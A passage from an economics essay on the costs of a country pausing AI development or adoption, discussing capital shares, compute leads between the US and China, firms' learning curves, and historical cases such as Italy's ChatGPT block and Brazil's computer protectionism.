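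AI would probably raise the second bracket too, because technology would improve faster and machines would go out of date sooner. If the bracket tripled to 24 per cent, a country with a capital share of 0.9 would halve its gap in 29 years rather than 87, which is still more than twice as long as in the first row.

### When machines do all the work

Diminishing returns to capital disappear once machines can do every job, including building more machines. The capital share is then 1, and the formula gives a catch-up speed of zero.

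Korinek and Suh's figure of 18 per cent growth comes from an economy like this, and it doesn't depend on how many machines a country already has. P and F would both grow at 18 per cent, so P's income would stay at 73 per cent of F's even if P could copy all of F's technology for free on the day it resumed.

P could still catch up in eight years by saving more. To grow at the necessary 22 per cent, it would have to invest 64 per cent of its output instead of the 56 per cent that Korinek and Suh assume. That would leave 36 per cent for consumption, compared with 44 per cent in F, and P's people would start from a lower income.

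In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply this reasoning to poor countries. They argue that these countries have been able to grow fast because they have plenty of workers with too little equipment, so importing machines and know-how makes those workers much more productive. Once machines no longer need workers, this source of growth disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil and minerals might help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

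Trammell and Patel assume that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Other economists dispute this, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If catch-up growth was already weak, poor countries have less to lose, but they still can't expect cheap labour to help them catch up once machines can replace it.

P has no pool of badly equipped workers, so this change would hurt it less than Mali. But a short lapse in investment would do P more lasting damage than before. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy, an heir who spends the inheritance can essentially never recover, because they can no longer start again by earning wages. Similarly, a country that invested less than its rival for two years and then only matched it would essentially never recover.

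### How close an economy would come to full automation

In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that capital's share of income would reach 100 per cent only if people kept no advantage over machines in any task, or if capital grew without limit. For capital to keep growing, the return on new machines must always cover depreciation plus the 3 to 5 per cent a year that savers want for waiting. If land or energy runs short, returns fall and capital eventually stops growing. Albrecht thinks capital's share could instead rise from about a third to between 50 and 80 per cent and settle there.

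With a bracket of 8 per cent, P would then take 17 to 43 years to halve its gap, which is slow, but the gap would not be permanent.

Albrecht also points out that fast progress makes machines obsolete. A graphics chip loses value when a better one comes out, even if it still works. Albrecht uses this to argue that investors will demand higher returns, but obsolescence would also help P catch up. F would soon have to replace much of the equipment that gave it its lead, while P could buy the newer version straight away. If depreciation were 20 per cent a year instead of 5, a country with a capital share of 0.7 would halve its gap in 10 years rather than 29. In the extreme case of a capital share of 1, faster obsolescence doesn't help P catch up, because both countries lose the same proportion of their machines.

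Trammell and Patel accept that land and other resources will eventually become scarce, but they think this may be a long way off. If natural resources continued to earn 5 per cent of income and machines earned the rest, P would need about 170 years to halve its gap, which is effectively never for any government planning a pause. Whether the capital share reaches exactly 100 per cent therefore matters less to P than whether it stops at 70 per cent or rises to 95, and nobody knows which of those is more likely.

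### Countries that mainly sell labour

Albrecht disagrees with Trammell and Patel about how far returns to capital will fall. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) are more concerned about the price of labour. They accept that poorer countries tend to catch up by adopting better technology and accumulating capital, but argue that AI could reduce the value of what these countries sell.

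In one economic model, a developing country has only workers, who make simple goods for export, and richer countries combine those goods with machines. Automation shifts some of the work to machines, which increases world output but reduces labour's share of it. If that share fell from 60 to 45 per cent, world output would have to rise by a third for workers to earn as much as before. With a smaller rise, the developing country would be worse off in absolute terms.

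The long run could be better for workers. Higher profits encourage people to build more machines, which makes labour relatively scarce and raises wages again. If capital and labour were the only inputs and savers' required return stayed the same, workers would end up better off. But if land or minerals were also scarce, their owners might gain so much that workers end up worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that AI could stop poorer countries from catching up with richer ones, as they have over the past half-century, and perhaps widen the gap again. They think China may be among the winners because it no longer relies on cheap labour.

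P would always have more than labour to sell. During an adoption pause, however, its people would still do work that machines did in F, and its exports would compete with F's cheaper ones. P's income might then be lower than the 104 in the earlier example, although its consumers would also benefit from cheaper imports.

### Machines from abroad

Foreign investors could help pay for P's missing factories and data centres, as British savers did for many overseas railways in the nineteenth century. P's output (everything produced inside the country) could then recover much sooner than its residents' income, because the foreign owners would keep the profits from their machines.

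The table uses the same assumptions as before, with foreigners supplying all the capital P lacks and earning the return they could get in F. Returns are before wear and tear.

| Capital share | How much more a machine earns in P than in F before the inflow | P's output after the inflow, as a share of F's | Income of P's residents, as a share of F's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 90% | 100% | 79% |
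| 0.6 | 24% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | nothing | 100%, if investors come at all | 73% |

At a capital share of one third, foreign investment would immediately raise the income of P's people from 73 to 79 per cent of F's, because better-equipped workers earn higher wages. It would hardly help them at a capital share of 0.9, because nearly all of P's extra output would go to the foreigners who owned the machines.

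The incentive to invest also disappears when P needs it most. An investor might put up with P's unfamiliar laws for a return 90 per cent higher, but probably not for one 4 per cent higher. P's government would have just halted an industry, and investors might want extra profit to cover the risk that it would do so again. F could also forbid some of the investment, as America has done with its most advanced chips.

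Trammell and Patel expect capital to move between countries much more easily after full automation, because a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce. Investors rarely ship old machines abroad, but they can build new ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries and puts all new investment into one. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade if the return is 5 per cent a year, or after one year if it is 100 per cent.

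P could therefore rebuild its output quickly if it offered investors good terms. But it would struggle to recover the lost income by taxing them, since they could build their next factory elsewhere just as quickly. Trammell and Patel think taxing capital heavily would require international agreement, which they doubt would be easy.

### Saving abroad during a pause

If income depends on owning machines, P's residents could protect themselves by owning some of F's. A ban on using advanced AI in P wouldn't necessarily stop them from buying shares in the foreign companies that used it.

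Suppose P's residents held a quarter of their wealth in F throughout the two-year pause, and that this share grew by 18 per cent a year while the rest grew by 2 per cent at home. In a fully automated economy, where income is proportional to wealth, they would end the pause with 79 per cent of the income of F's residents, compared with 73 per cent if they had kept all their wealth at home. With half their wealth in F, they would have 86 per cent. P's output would fall equally far behind in all three cases, because the machines they owned abroad would be in F.

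In practice, P's residents would find it hard to move that much wealth. Much of what a country owns is housing, roads and public buildings, which it can't easily exchange for shares in foreign robot makers. Residents would also have to buy the shares before other investors expected the boom, because afterwards the share price would already include much of the future profit.

Small savers may not have access to the best investments. Trammell and Patel note that fast-growing AI companies often stay private for years and raise money from large investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by 2025. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares of any kind. P might therefore do better with a national fund, which could invest on the same terms as large investors and share the returns among all residents. If only P's wealthiest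 residents invested abroad, average income could hold up while most people became poorer relative to people in F.

Saving abroad would also be at odds with the reasons for some pauses. If P had paused because it thought advanced AI was dangerous, its savings would pay for F to build more of it. F's government could also tax or confiscate P's shares, most probably during the kind of conflict in which P would need them.

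### America's lead in computing power

Parrack bases the case for slowing American AI research on the country's lead over China in computing power, or compute. Parrack proposes a mild development pause in which American companies would limit the compute they use for research while continuing to sell AI to customers.

Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about 9 to 1. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts it at about 7 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of the total and China 12 per cent, or just over 6 to 1.

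A large advantage in compute gives a smaller advantage in research speed. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but researchers often have to see the results of one experiment before designing the next.

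The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's speed with a little under 30 per cent of its own compute. If it used twice as much research compute as the Chinese lab, it would still pull ahead, though not as quickly as it could. It could use its remaining compute for safety, security or customers.

Slowing research would also leave the United States with more compute for running AI in its economy and armed forces. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States only matches that, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times as much as China.

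Parrack adds that going more slowly might cause little delay even in research. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that avoided such accidents by working at a steadier pace might progress as fast as one that rushed.

Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this objection, arguing that China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to match the best American models, and that it had enough when the leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips. By 2030, however, training one frontier model may take millions of chips. And if the 9-to-1 estimate is right, any American company with more than a ninth of America's compute has more than all of China. Pooling might still let China match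 American models, but it would leave fewer chips for Chinese businesses to run them on. So the objection is stronger against America's lead in research than against its lead in using AI.

Another objection is that export controls could fail while America was going slowly. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, describes a scenario for 2028 in which the United States leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies use the extra compute to catch up. This would undermine Parrack's case more directly, because it would shrink the advantage the plan relies on. China would find it much harder to close the gap with chips it made itself. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the most advanced chips require a machine that only ASML has managed to make, and catching up will take China many years. The main danger is that China would import or smuggle the chips, so America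 could slow its research more safely if it also enforced its export rules.

The last objection Parrack takes up is that America might also lose its lead in AI models by accident. Today's gap is a poor guide to this risk. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking how large the gap would be if America slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much comes from America. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a domestic slowdown to slow China's progress too, since China would have less to copy.

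If American labs nevertheless fell six months behind and then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times China's pace, they would catch up in just under seven months. But Parrack's estimate assumes that both sides have equally capable AI. If AI was doing much of the research and China had the better AI, Chinese research would speed up, and the American advantage in chips might no longer be enough. America would therefore have to notice that it was losing its lead while its own models were still nearly as good as China's, which would be difficult if Chinese companies kept their best models secret.

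### Keeping construction going

Parrack's argument works only if America keeps building data centres and power plants. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could slow its research without leaving its machines idle. In their example, the share of compute used to develop more capable models falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. They estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

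The company in this example would have 2.7 times as much compute for its customers as before. This kind of development pause could make AI cheaper and easier to obtain, so P's firms might use more of it during the pause than they would have without one. P's models would be older than F's, but P would still have its machines and still be using AI.

Catching up is much harder if the pause also stops construction. Suppose compute in F doubles every year while P builds nothing for two years. P then resumes with a quarter of F's compute. Even if P doubled its compute every nine months after that, it would need six years to catch up. It might not manage that pace, because it would be competing with F for the same chips, transformers and electricians.

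America's lead over China would not last long either. If China doubled its compute every year and the United States added none, a 9-to-1 advantage would fall to just over 2 to 1 in two years, and the two countries would be level in a little more than three. The leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage would disappear in under two years. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects leads in compute to reinforce themselves, because the country with the most compute can train the best models, use them most widely and run the experiments that improve them further. A country that stopped building could therefore fall further and further behind.

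Data centre construction could slow during a pause even if the government allowed it. Companies build data centres partly to train better models, and if they can't do that, they may not expect enough revenue to justify the cost. Customer demand for existing models might make up the shortfall, especially if those models were useful and cheap, but investors would have to expect that demand before they funded construction.

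P could lose less from waiting by building the longest-lasting parts first. Power plants, grid connections and the shells of data centres take years to build and stay useful for decades, whereas chips go out of date quickly. If P had the sites and electricity ready, it could resume with the newest chips instead of ones it had bought two years earlier and barely used. It would still have to order the chips well before the pause ended, because F's companies would want the same ones and might already have bought most of the supply.

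## Learning to use AI: skills, data and reorganisation

P could resume with F's best models and the newest chips and still get less out of them than F does. Its firms would have to learn which jobs AI does well, how to catch its mistakes and how to reorganise their employees' work around it. F's firms would already have spent two years learning this. P's firms could keep learning during a development pause because they could still use existing AI, but an adoption pause would stop most of this learning.

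### Late arrival and light use

A country can fall behind in a technology by adopting it late or using it little. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured both for 25 major technologies, from mechanical spindles to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries.

Late arrival and light use of a technology are hard to tell apart at any one date. A country may have few telephones because it got them recently, or because it has had them for decades but never installed many. Comin and Mestieri distinguish the two by how use changes over time. A technology usually spreads fast at first and then more slowly. If growth in use is still slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. If growth has settled into a steady trend but the country has few telephones for its income, it uses them lightly.

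On average, a technology took 42 years from its invention to reach a country. Spindles took 130 years, personal computers 14 and the internet 6. These lags shrank everywhere, but about 40 per cent faster outside the West, so poorer countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones do.

By contrast, the gap in intensity of use was larger for newer inventions. Non-Western countries used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones. The average country's use of spindles was 17 per cent below the Western level, and its use of the internet was 53 per cent below. The trend is uneven, since the shortfall was 73 per cent for cars, which are a century older than the internet.

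In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in technology use account for about three quarters of the increase. In the nineteenth century the gap grew mainly because technologies reached the rest of the world later, and in the twentieth mainly because they were used less there. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why some countries use a technology so little, and they discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

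An adoption pause delays AI's arrival in P. P's government can end the pause by changing the law, but it can't legislate for intensive use. P used technology as intensively as F before the pause, so it has a good chance of doing so again. If P used AI less intensively than F, it would never get the full boost to growth, as Latham-Proença notes, and it would keep falling further behind.

### Who uses AI now

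Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The table combines figures for early 2026 from Microsoft (2026) with later ones from *微软报告* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
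| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The United Arab Emirates leads in AI use with more than 70 per cent, followed by Singapore with 64 per cent. Ireland, France and Norway are close to 50 per cent. The United States builds most of the leading models but ranks 21st in using them, so a country evidently doesn't need to develop the best AI to use AI widely.

The gap between North and South, which Microsoft describes as widening, grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the South's rate stayed at about 56 per cent of the North's.

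These figures show access better than productive use. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, just like an engineer who works with AI all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts from anonymised activity on its own platforms and scales it up to each country's population. Coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

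The gap between poor and rich countries looks much wider in some other data. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) found that people in low-income countries used ChatGPT about a tenth as much as people in high-income ones. Many poor countries lack reliable electricity, and chatbots are hard to use for people who can't read. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management and institutions to these obstacles.

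P has electricity and literate workers, so a comparison among rich countries is more relevant to it. Chaar and colleagues cite OECD projections in which, over ten years, AI raises labour productivity in Italy and Japan only about half as much as in the United States. Firms in all three countries can buy the same models. The projections differ because Italy and Japan have fewer of the industries that AI helps most, and because their firms would probably adopt it more slowly.

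Even where many people use AI, their employers often haven't adapted to it. In a Microsoft survey covered in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 66 per cent of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier. Only 24 per cent thought their company's leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy, compared with 26 per cent worldwide. Microsoft sells AI to these companies, and people may overrate their own work in a survey, but the low figure for agreement among leaders doesn't obviously serve Microsoft's interests.

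### What comes only with practice

Suppose an insurance company in F starts using AI to handle claims. Its staff gradually learn which claims the AI gets wrong. Managers stop sending every claim through three departments, let the AI settle the simple ones, and move experienced staff to the disputed ones. The company records which decisions customers successfully challenge and can use those records to improve the system. Meanwhile, other firms start specialising in checking AI decisions or connecting AI to old insurance databases.

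An insurer in P can buy the same model as F's insurer on the day the pause ends, but the skills, data and reorganisation don't come with it. It could hire F's specialist firms or a manager who has already run such a reorganisation. However, it can't buy records of how its own customers, under P's laws, respond to an AI's decisions. It also has to persuade its own departments to give up work, which F's insurer can't do for it.

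Learning of this kind takes time that would otherwise go into handling claims. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result a productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a major new technology put a lot of work into training and redesign. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output, so measured productivity dips. It rises later, when the redesigned firm starts to produce more.

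The table gives a made-up example in which AI brings a one-off gain. F takes three years to learn to use it. Its output drops from 100 to 97 during that time, then rises to 110. P adopts AI two years after F. The last column shows what would happen if P learned in one year.

| Year | Output of F | Output of P if it takes three years to learn | Output of P if it takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
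| 3 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| 4–5 | 110 | 97 | 110 |
| 6 onwards | 110 | 110 | 110 |

During the pause, P looks richer than F because none of its staff are reorganising. P falls behind only in year 4, more than a year after the pause ends, when its output is 88 per cent of F's. A government that judged the pause by its first two years would therefore think it had not reduced output.

If P learns in one year, it never falls behind. Over the first five years it produces slightly more than F, 517 against 511, because F did most of the experimenting. P produces more in total whenever it learns in less than about a year and a half, which is half the time F took. This is a rare case in which a latecomer recovers its lost income. The recovery depends on AI raising output only once, by about 13 per cent from its level during the dip. If AI kept raising F's growth, P's two years of missed growth would soon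 outweigh its savings on reorganisation.

### Where the skilled jobs stay

Jobs that involve a new technology can stay near where it was developed for a very long time. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, searched American patents for phrases that nobody had used before 1970, such as "cloud computing", and used Wikipedia to pick out those that described technologies. They found 51 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned one of the resulting 1,286 technologies.

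More than half of the technologies that companies discussed most with their investors came from Silicon Valley or the cities between Boston and Washington. Hiring spread to other places as a technology matured, but so slowly that the jobs would take over 50 years to even out geographically. The places that pioneered a technology kept a disproportionate share of its high-skill jobs for about four decades.

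Jobs using a technology spread much faster than jobs developing or producing it. The share of these advertised jobs that required a college degree fell from 57 per cent when a technology emerged to about 50 per cent 30 years later. Kalyani and colleagues attribute this partly to standardisation, which makes a new tool easy enough for most people to use. They found little sign that training or experience with the technology was responsible.

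A country that paused development could therefore lose some of its best-paid jobs for decades, even if its other industries soon used AI as well as F's did. But a place that pioneered today's AI might keep its engineers through a two-year pause, especially if they could work on serving customers. The risk would be greater if an important new kind of AI emerged elsewhere during the pause.

The study covers only the United States, where an engineer can move from Ohio to California without a visa. National borders could help P keep its engineers, but they could also keep out the foreign experts it needed after the pause. The data also describe advertised jobs, which companies may not have filled, and leave out any jobs the technologies destroyed.

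### Do data advantages compound?

F's firms would have two more years of records from using AI. These records could give them a growing advantage, because firms can use the data to improve their products, which attracts more customers and so produces more data. But firms usually learn less from each additional record.

In many statistical problems the typical error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Suppose F's insurer and P's insurer each collect a million useful records a year, and P's starts two years later. When P's insurer has one million records and F's has three million, P's error is 73 per cent larger. When P's has 10 million and F's has 12 million, the gap is still two million records, but P's error is only 10 per cent larger.

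A larger flow of data is harder to overcome. If F's insurer collected ten times as many records each year, P's error would remain about three times as large as F's. P's data disadvantage would therefore last mainly if its firms lost customers to F's during the pause. That is less likely in insurance, where each country has its own rules and companies, than in software that people buy from anywhere. A head start also lasts longer for rare events, such as unusual kinds of fraud, because it takes years to collect enough examples.

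Old records also lose value. Notes on working around a two-year-old model's mistakes are of little use once a new model no longer makes them. For general-purpose models, customers' data does not seem to have been decisive so far. When Airbnb runs Alibaba's models on its own servers, Alibaba presumably learns little from those conversations, yet the best open-weight models still trail the frontier by only months.

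P's position would be worse if its firms rented F's models under contracts that let F's developers learn from the firms' data. P would then be paying to improve F's products as well as its own. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* (2026) describes a similar risk for Africa, which could end up exporting raw data and importing the algorithms that others build with it.

### Learning from the frontier's mistakes

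P's insurer wouldn't have to repeat every step of F's three years. It could see which kinds of claims F's insurers had handed to AI and which they had later taken back, and it could buy software that had already been through several versions. But F's companies would publicise their successes more readily than their failures, so P would learn most about the failures by hiring people who had seen them.

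AI would also be easier to use by then. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models getting better at Asian languages, and in early 2026 use grew most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. A firm that waited for a model that understood Korean avoided a lot of work that early adopters had to do themselves.

P could also use AI as a teacher, which should shorten the time it needs for training. But AI can't reveal what F's companies keep secret, and a lack of explanations usually isn't why two departments refuse to merge. If such disputes take up most of the time P's firms spend learning to use AI, AI teaching won't cut that time in half.

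Brookings makes a stronger case for waiting, arguing that for Africa "the greatest risk is not missing the AI revolution, but joining it too early". A community hospital in Gabon still keeps its patient register by hand, so it has no digital records for an AI to use. Only 38 per cent of Africans are online, against 68 per cent of people worldwide. Ghana built factories in the 1950s and 1960s before it had the suppliers to support them, and its industrialisation faltered. Brookings wants governments to build digital payments, identity systems and data centres first, set rules for data, and introduce AI no faster than labour markets can absorb it. About 12 million Africans start looking for work each year, but African economies create only about 3 million formal jobs.

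Its example of a successful latecomer is Pix, Brazil's digital payment system, which has over 160 million users and has become a model for other countries. Pix shows that a country can start late and still do something better than the pioneers. But Brazil succeeded by building a system, and it is not clear that waiting helped. Payments are also an easy case, because a business can change how it pays without changing how it makes things. Chaar and colleagues found that poorer countries had skipped stages in communications, for example by adopting mobile phones without first building many landlines, but not in advanced factory automation. Much of what P would have to adopt after a pause is closer to factory automation.

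The argument for sequencing also applies less to P than to Gabon, since P already has digital records and payments. P could still use an adoption pause to prepare, by cleaning up hospital records or deciding who is liable when an AI makes a mistake. This would shorten its learning time afterwards. But it could do most of that without a pause, and F's firms would be doing it too.

### A short halt in new models

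Slow reorganisation increases the economic loss from an adoption pause, because P's firms start reorganising later. It reduces the loss from a development pause because, if P's firms are years behind what existing models can do, they can keep improving for years without new ones.

How much this protects P depends on why its firms are behind. Suppose they are five years behind today's models, and model development stops for two years.

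- If the firms are limited by how fast they can reorganise, they need five years to make full use of today's models. By then development has been running again for three years, so they never run out of new abilities to adopt and the pause costs them no output.
- If every new model simply takes five years to reach the workplace, firms notice nothing until year 5, and then they stall for two years. The pause costs as much as it would have without the lag, but later. P could avoid the stall only by cutting the lag from five years to three in the meantime.

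Real economies probably contain both kinds of firm, as well as some with no backlog. A software company that switches to each new model within days would feel a halt immediately, while a hospital still digitising its records might not notice it.

Firms might reorganise faster during a development pause. A manager who expects a much better model in three months has a reason to put off redesigning a department around the current one. If models stayed the same for two years, that reason would disappear. But firms might invest less if they took the pause as a sign that stricter rules were coming.

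Some economists expect reorganisation and other bottlenecks to limit growth even if AI advances very fast. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, yet they regard 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for annual growth over the next 10 to 15 years (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026, as summarised by OODA Loop). They call this "already massive", since an economy growing at 4.7 per cent doubles in 15 years. If growth would otherwise be 2 per cent, AI adds 2 to 3 points, and P would end up 4 to 6 per cent behind if its use of AI fell two years behind F's. A two-year development pause should leave P less far behind than that, because P would have a backlog to draw on.

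*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason for slow growth besides reorganisation. Production consists of many steps, and the slowest ones, which Jones calls weak links, limit the whole process. The blog Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, summarises some of the calculations. A modern desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but American growth has stayed near 2 per cent. In one illustration, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 per cent.

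If that 19 per cent were spread evenly over 20 years, AI would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth. A two-year delay would then leave P less than 2 per cent behind, and the gap would close once P had completed the same transition.

### When a short halt becomes expensive

Because of weak links, a delay in AI loses little output when few steps of a job are automated and much more when most are. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and AI can do a step almost instantly. Automating the first step cuts the job from ten hours to nine, so a worker gets through 11 per cent more jobs. Automating the ninth cuts it from two hours to one and doubles the number of jobs. A two-year pause would lose far more output if it delayed the model needed for the ninth step than if it delayed the model needed for the first. Jones therefore expects growth to accelerate only once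 AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

Moll and Imas list five conditions for double-digit growth, all of which would have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and don't shift their spending to scarce resources or human services.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
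4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology itself advance explosively.

They doubt that all five will hold in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. But the first and fifth conditions would weaken the case that a development pause would do little economic harm. If AI agents could learn a job from the same instructions as a new employee, firms would need much less reorganisation and would soon use up their backlog. AI developers don't take years to adopt their own models, so if those models do most of the research, a halt slows the next advance straight away, although its effect on the rest of the economy might take years to appear.

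Economists and AI researchers disagree about how soon this could happen. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Jones and Tonetti built a model around weak links, and in its fastest scenario growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to the blogger Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, believing that automation would come sooner than Jones assumes.

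Both numbers imply that the timing of a pause matters a great deal. If P's use of AI fell two years behind F's while F was growing at 13 per cent, F would end up about 25 per cent ahead. At 30 per cent growth, it would be 75 per cent ahead. A government considering a development pause would therefore benefit from measuring how long its firms take to put a new model to full use. While this takes years, a short pause costs little because firms still have a backlog of existing AI to put to use, but that backlog is gone once it takes only weeks across most of the economy.

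## What happened when countries held a technology back

No country has paused advanced AI for years and then resumed, but some have restricted another technology, or an early version of AI, and later let it in. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks, Brazil kept out foreign personal computers for about 15 years, and Japan limited contact with the outside world for over two centuries. Italian programmers were back to normal within weeks, while Japan took about 30 years to start catching up with Britain.

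### Italy: four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after responding to those concerns.

Several economists have studied the block's effect by comparing programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using data from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that programmers in Italy published about 50 per cent fewer software releases in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that disguise a user's location, and setting these up may have taken programmers some time. But only about 2 per cent of the programmers published a release on a typical day, and broader measures of their activity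 did not fall significantly.

The same economists later replaced this paper with one on over 36,000 programmers and came to a different conclusion. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found no general fall in output among experienced programmers, though they did slightly fewer routine tasks, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did better, and were about 10 per cent more likely to be active in the first two working days without ChatGPT. ChatGPT often got code wrong in 2023, and beginners may have lost time to mistakes they couldn't spot.

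Neither paper covers the weeks after the block ended. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. Output in Italy was 6.4 per cent lower during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Novices' output fell by 15.2 per cent, which contradicts the finding that beginners did better. Bonabi and colleagues say that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the block, but by then the difference from before the block was not statistically significant. Italians also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the block, though this result is less certain. The rate at which they took up new languages also returned to normal afterwards.

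The studies disagree about how much harm Italy's four-week ChatGPT block did, but none found clear evidence of lasting harm. This is only mildly encouraging for P. Italians could still use GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and ChatGPT was only four months old, so few companies had probably reorganised around it. The best AI models also barely improved during the block. Italian programmers had to resume using a familiar tool, whereas P's firms would have to catch up with competitors that had spent two years using better ones.

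Investors seem to have been more worried than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse during the block than shares in less exposed firms. Four weeks of slightly lower output could hardly reduce a company's value by that much. If the estimate is right, investors probably feared that the block would last or that stricter rules would follow, and P's investors might react the same way.

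### Brazil: 15 years of home-made computers

In 1977 Brazil's military government began to protect domestic computer makers from foreign competition. Foreign companies could still make mainframes in Brazil, but the government shut them out of the microcomputer market. Brazilian firms reverse-engineered American designs and built their own versions, at first mostly simple machines and later copies of IBM's PC. The government wanted to build up an industry, not to pause computing, but the effect on companies that needed computers was similar to a partial adoption pause, because they had to use worse or more expensive machines than their foreign competitors.

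*Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) uses newspaper price lists for 513 models of Brazilian computer sold between 1984 and 1992 to estimate what buyers paid for features such as memory and disk space. It then compares these estimates with similar ones for the United States. A comparable computer typically cost 70 to 100 per cent more in Brazil, though official exchange rates distort the figures for some years.

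By their measure, Brazilian computer buyers in 1985 got the value for money that American buyers had got in mid-1981. Brazil's computers improved rapidly, but American ones improved faster, and by 1990 Brazil was more than five years behind.

Part of the problem was that Brazil also protected parts suppliers. Computer makers had to buy components such as transistors and picture tubes from Brazilian firms, which charged two to five times the world price. The restrictions also held back exporters such as carmakers, which needed computer-controlled machine tools. A country that insisted on domestically made AI chips after a pause could raise costs for the rest of its economy in the same way.

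Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, had promised to phase out the protection by the end of 1992. Brazilian firms cut prices and dropped inefficient models before the barriers were gone. In dollars, the price of a computer of given quality had been falling by 4.6 per cent a quarter, and after 1990 it fell by 15 per cent. In Brazilian currency, adjusted for inflation, the change was much smaller, from 6.6 to 9.4 per cent. Brazil had extreme inflation at the time, so neither figure is very reliable. Luzio and Greenstein estimate that the lag shrank to about four years, but their data end in 1992 and don't show how long the remaining lag lasted.

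These figures cover only computers made legally in Brazil. By some estimates, smugglers were supplying 65 per cent of the personal computers sold there by 1991. Many individuals therefore had modern machines, but large companies and government offices, which were easy to raid, did not. If people evaded P's restrictions as widely as they did Brazil's, P's use of AI would trail F's by less than the official length of the pause.

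Opening Brazil's market helped buyers much more than it helped the domestic industry. Several Brazilian firms declined steeply, and many engineers lost their jobs. Those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals. Similarly, after a development pause, P's offices and factories could soon be using the best foreign AI while its own developers never recover.

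Protection was also expensive while it lasted. Luzio and Greenstein first estimated the loss to buyers at about a third of what they spent on Brazilian microcomputers, then lowered the estimate to nearly 20 per cent in their 1995 paper.

### Japan: 30 years before catching up

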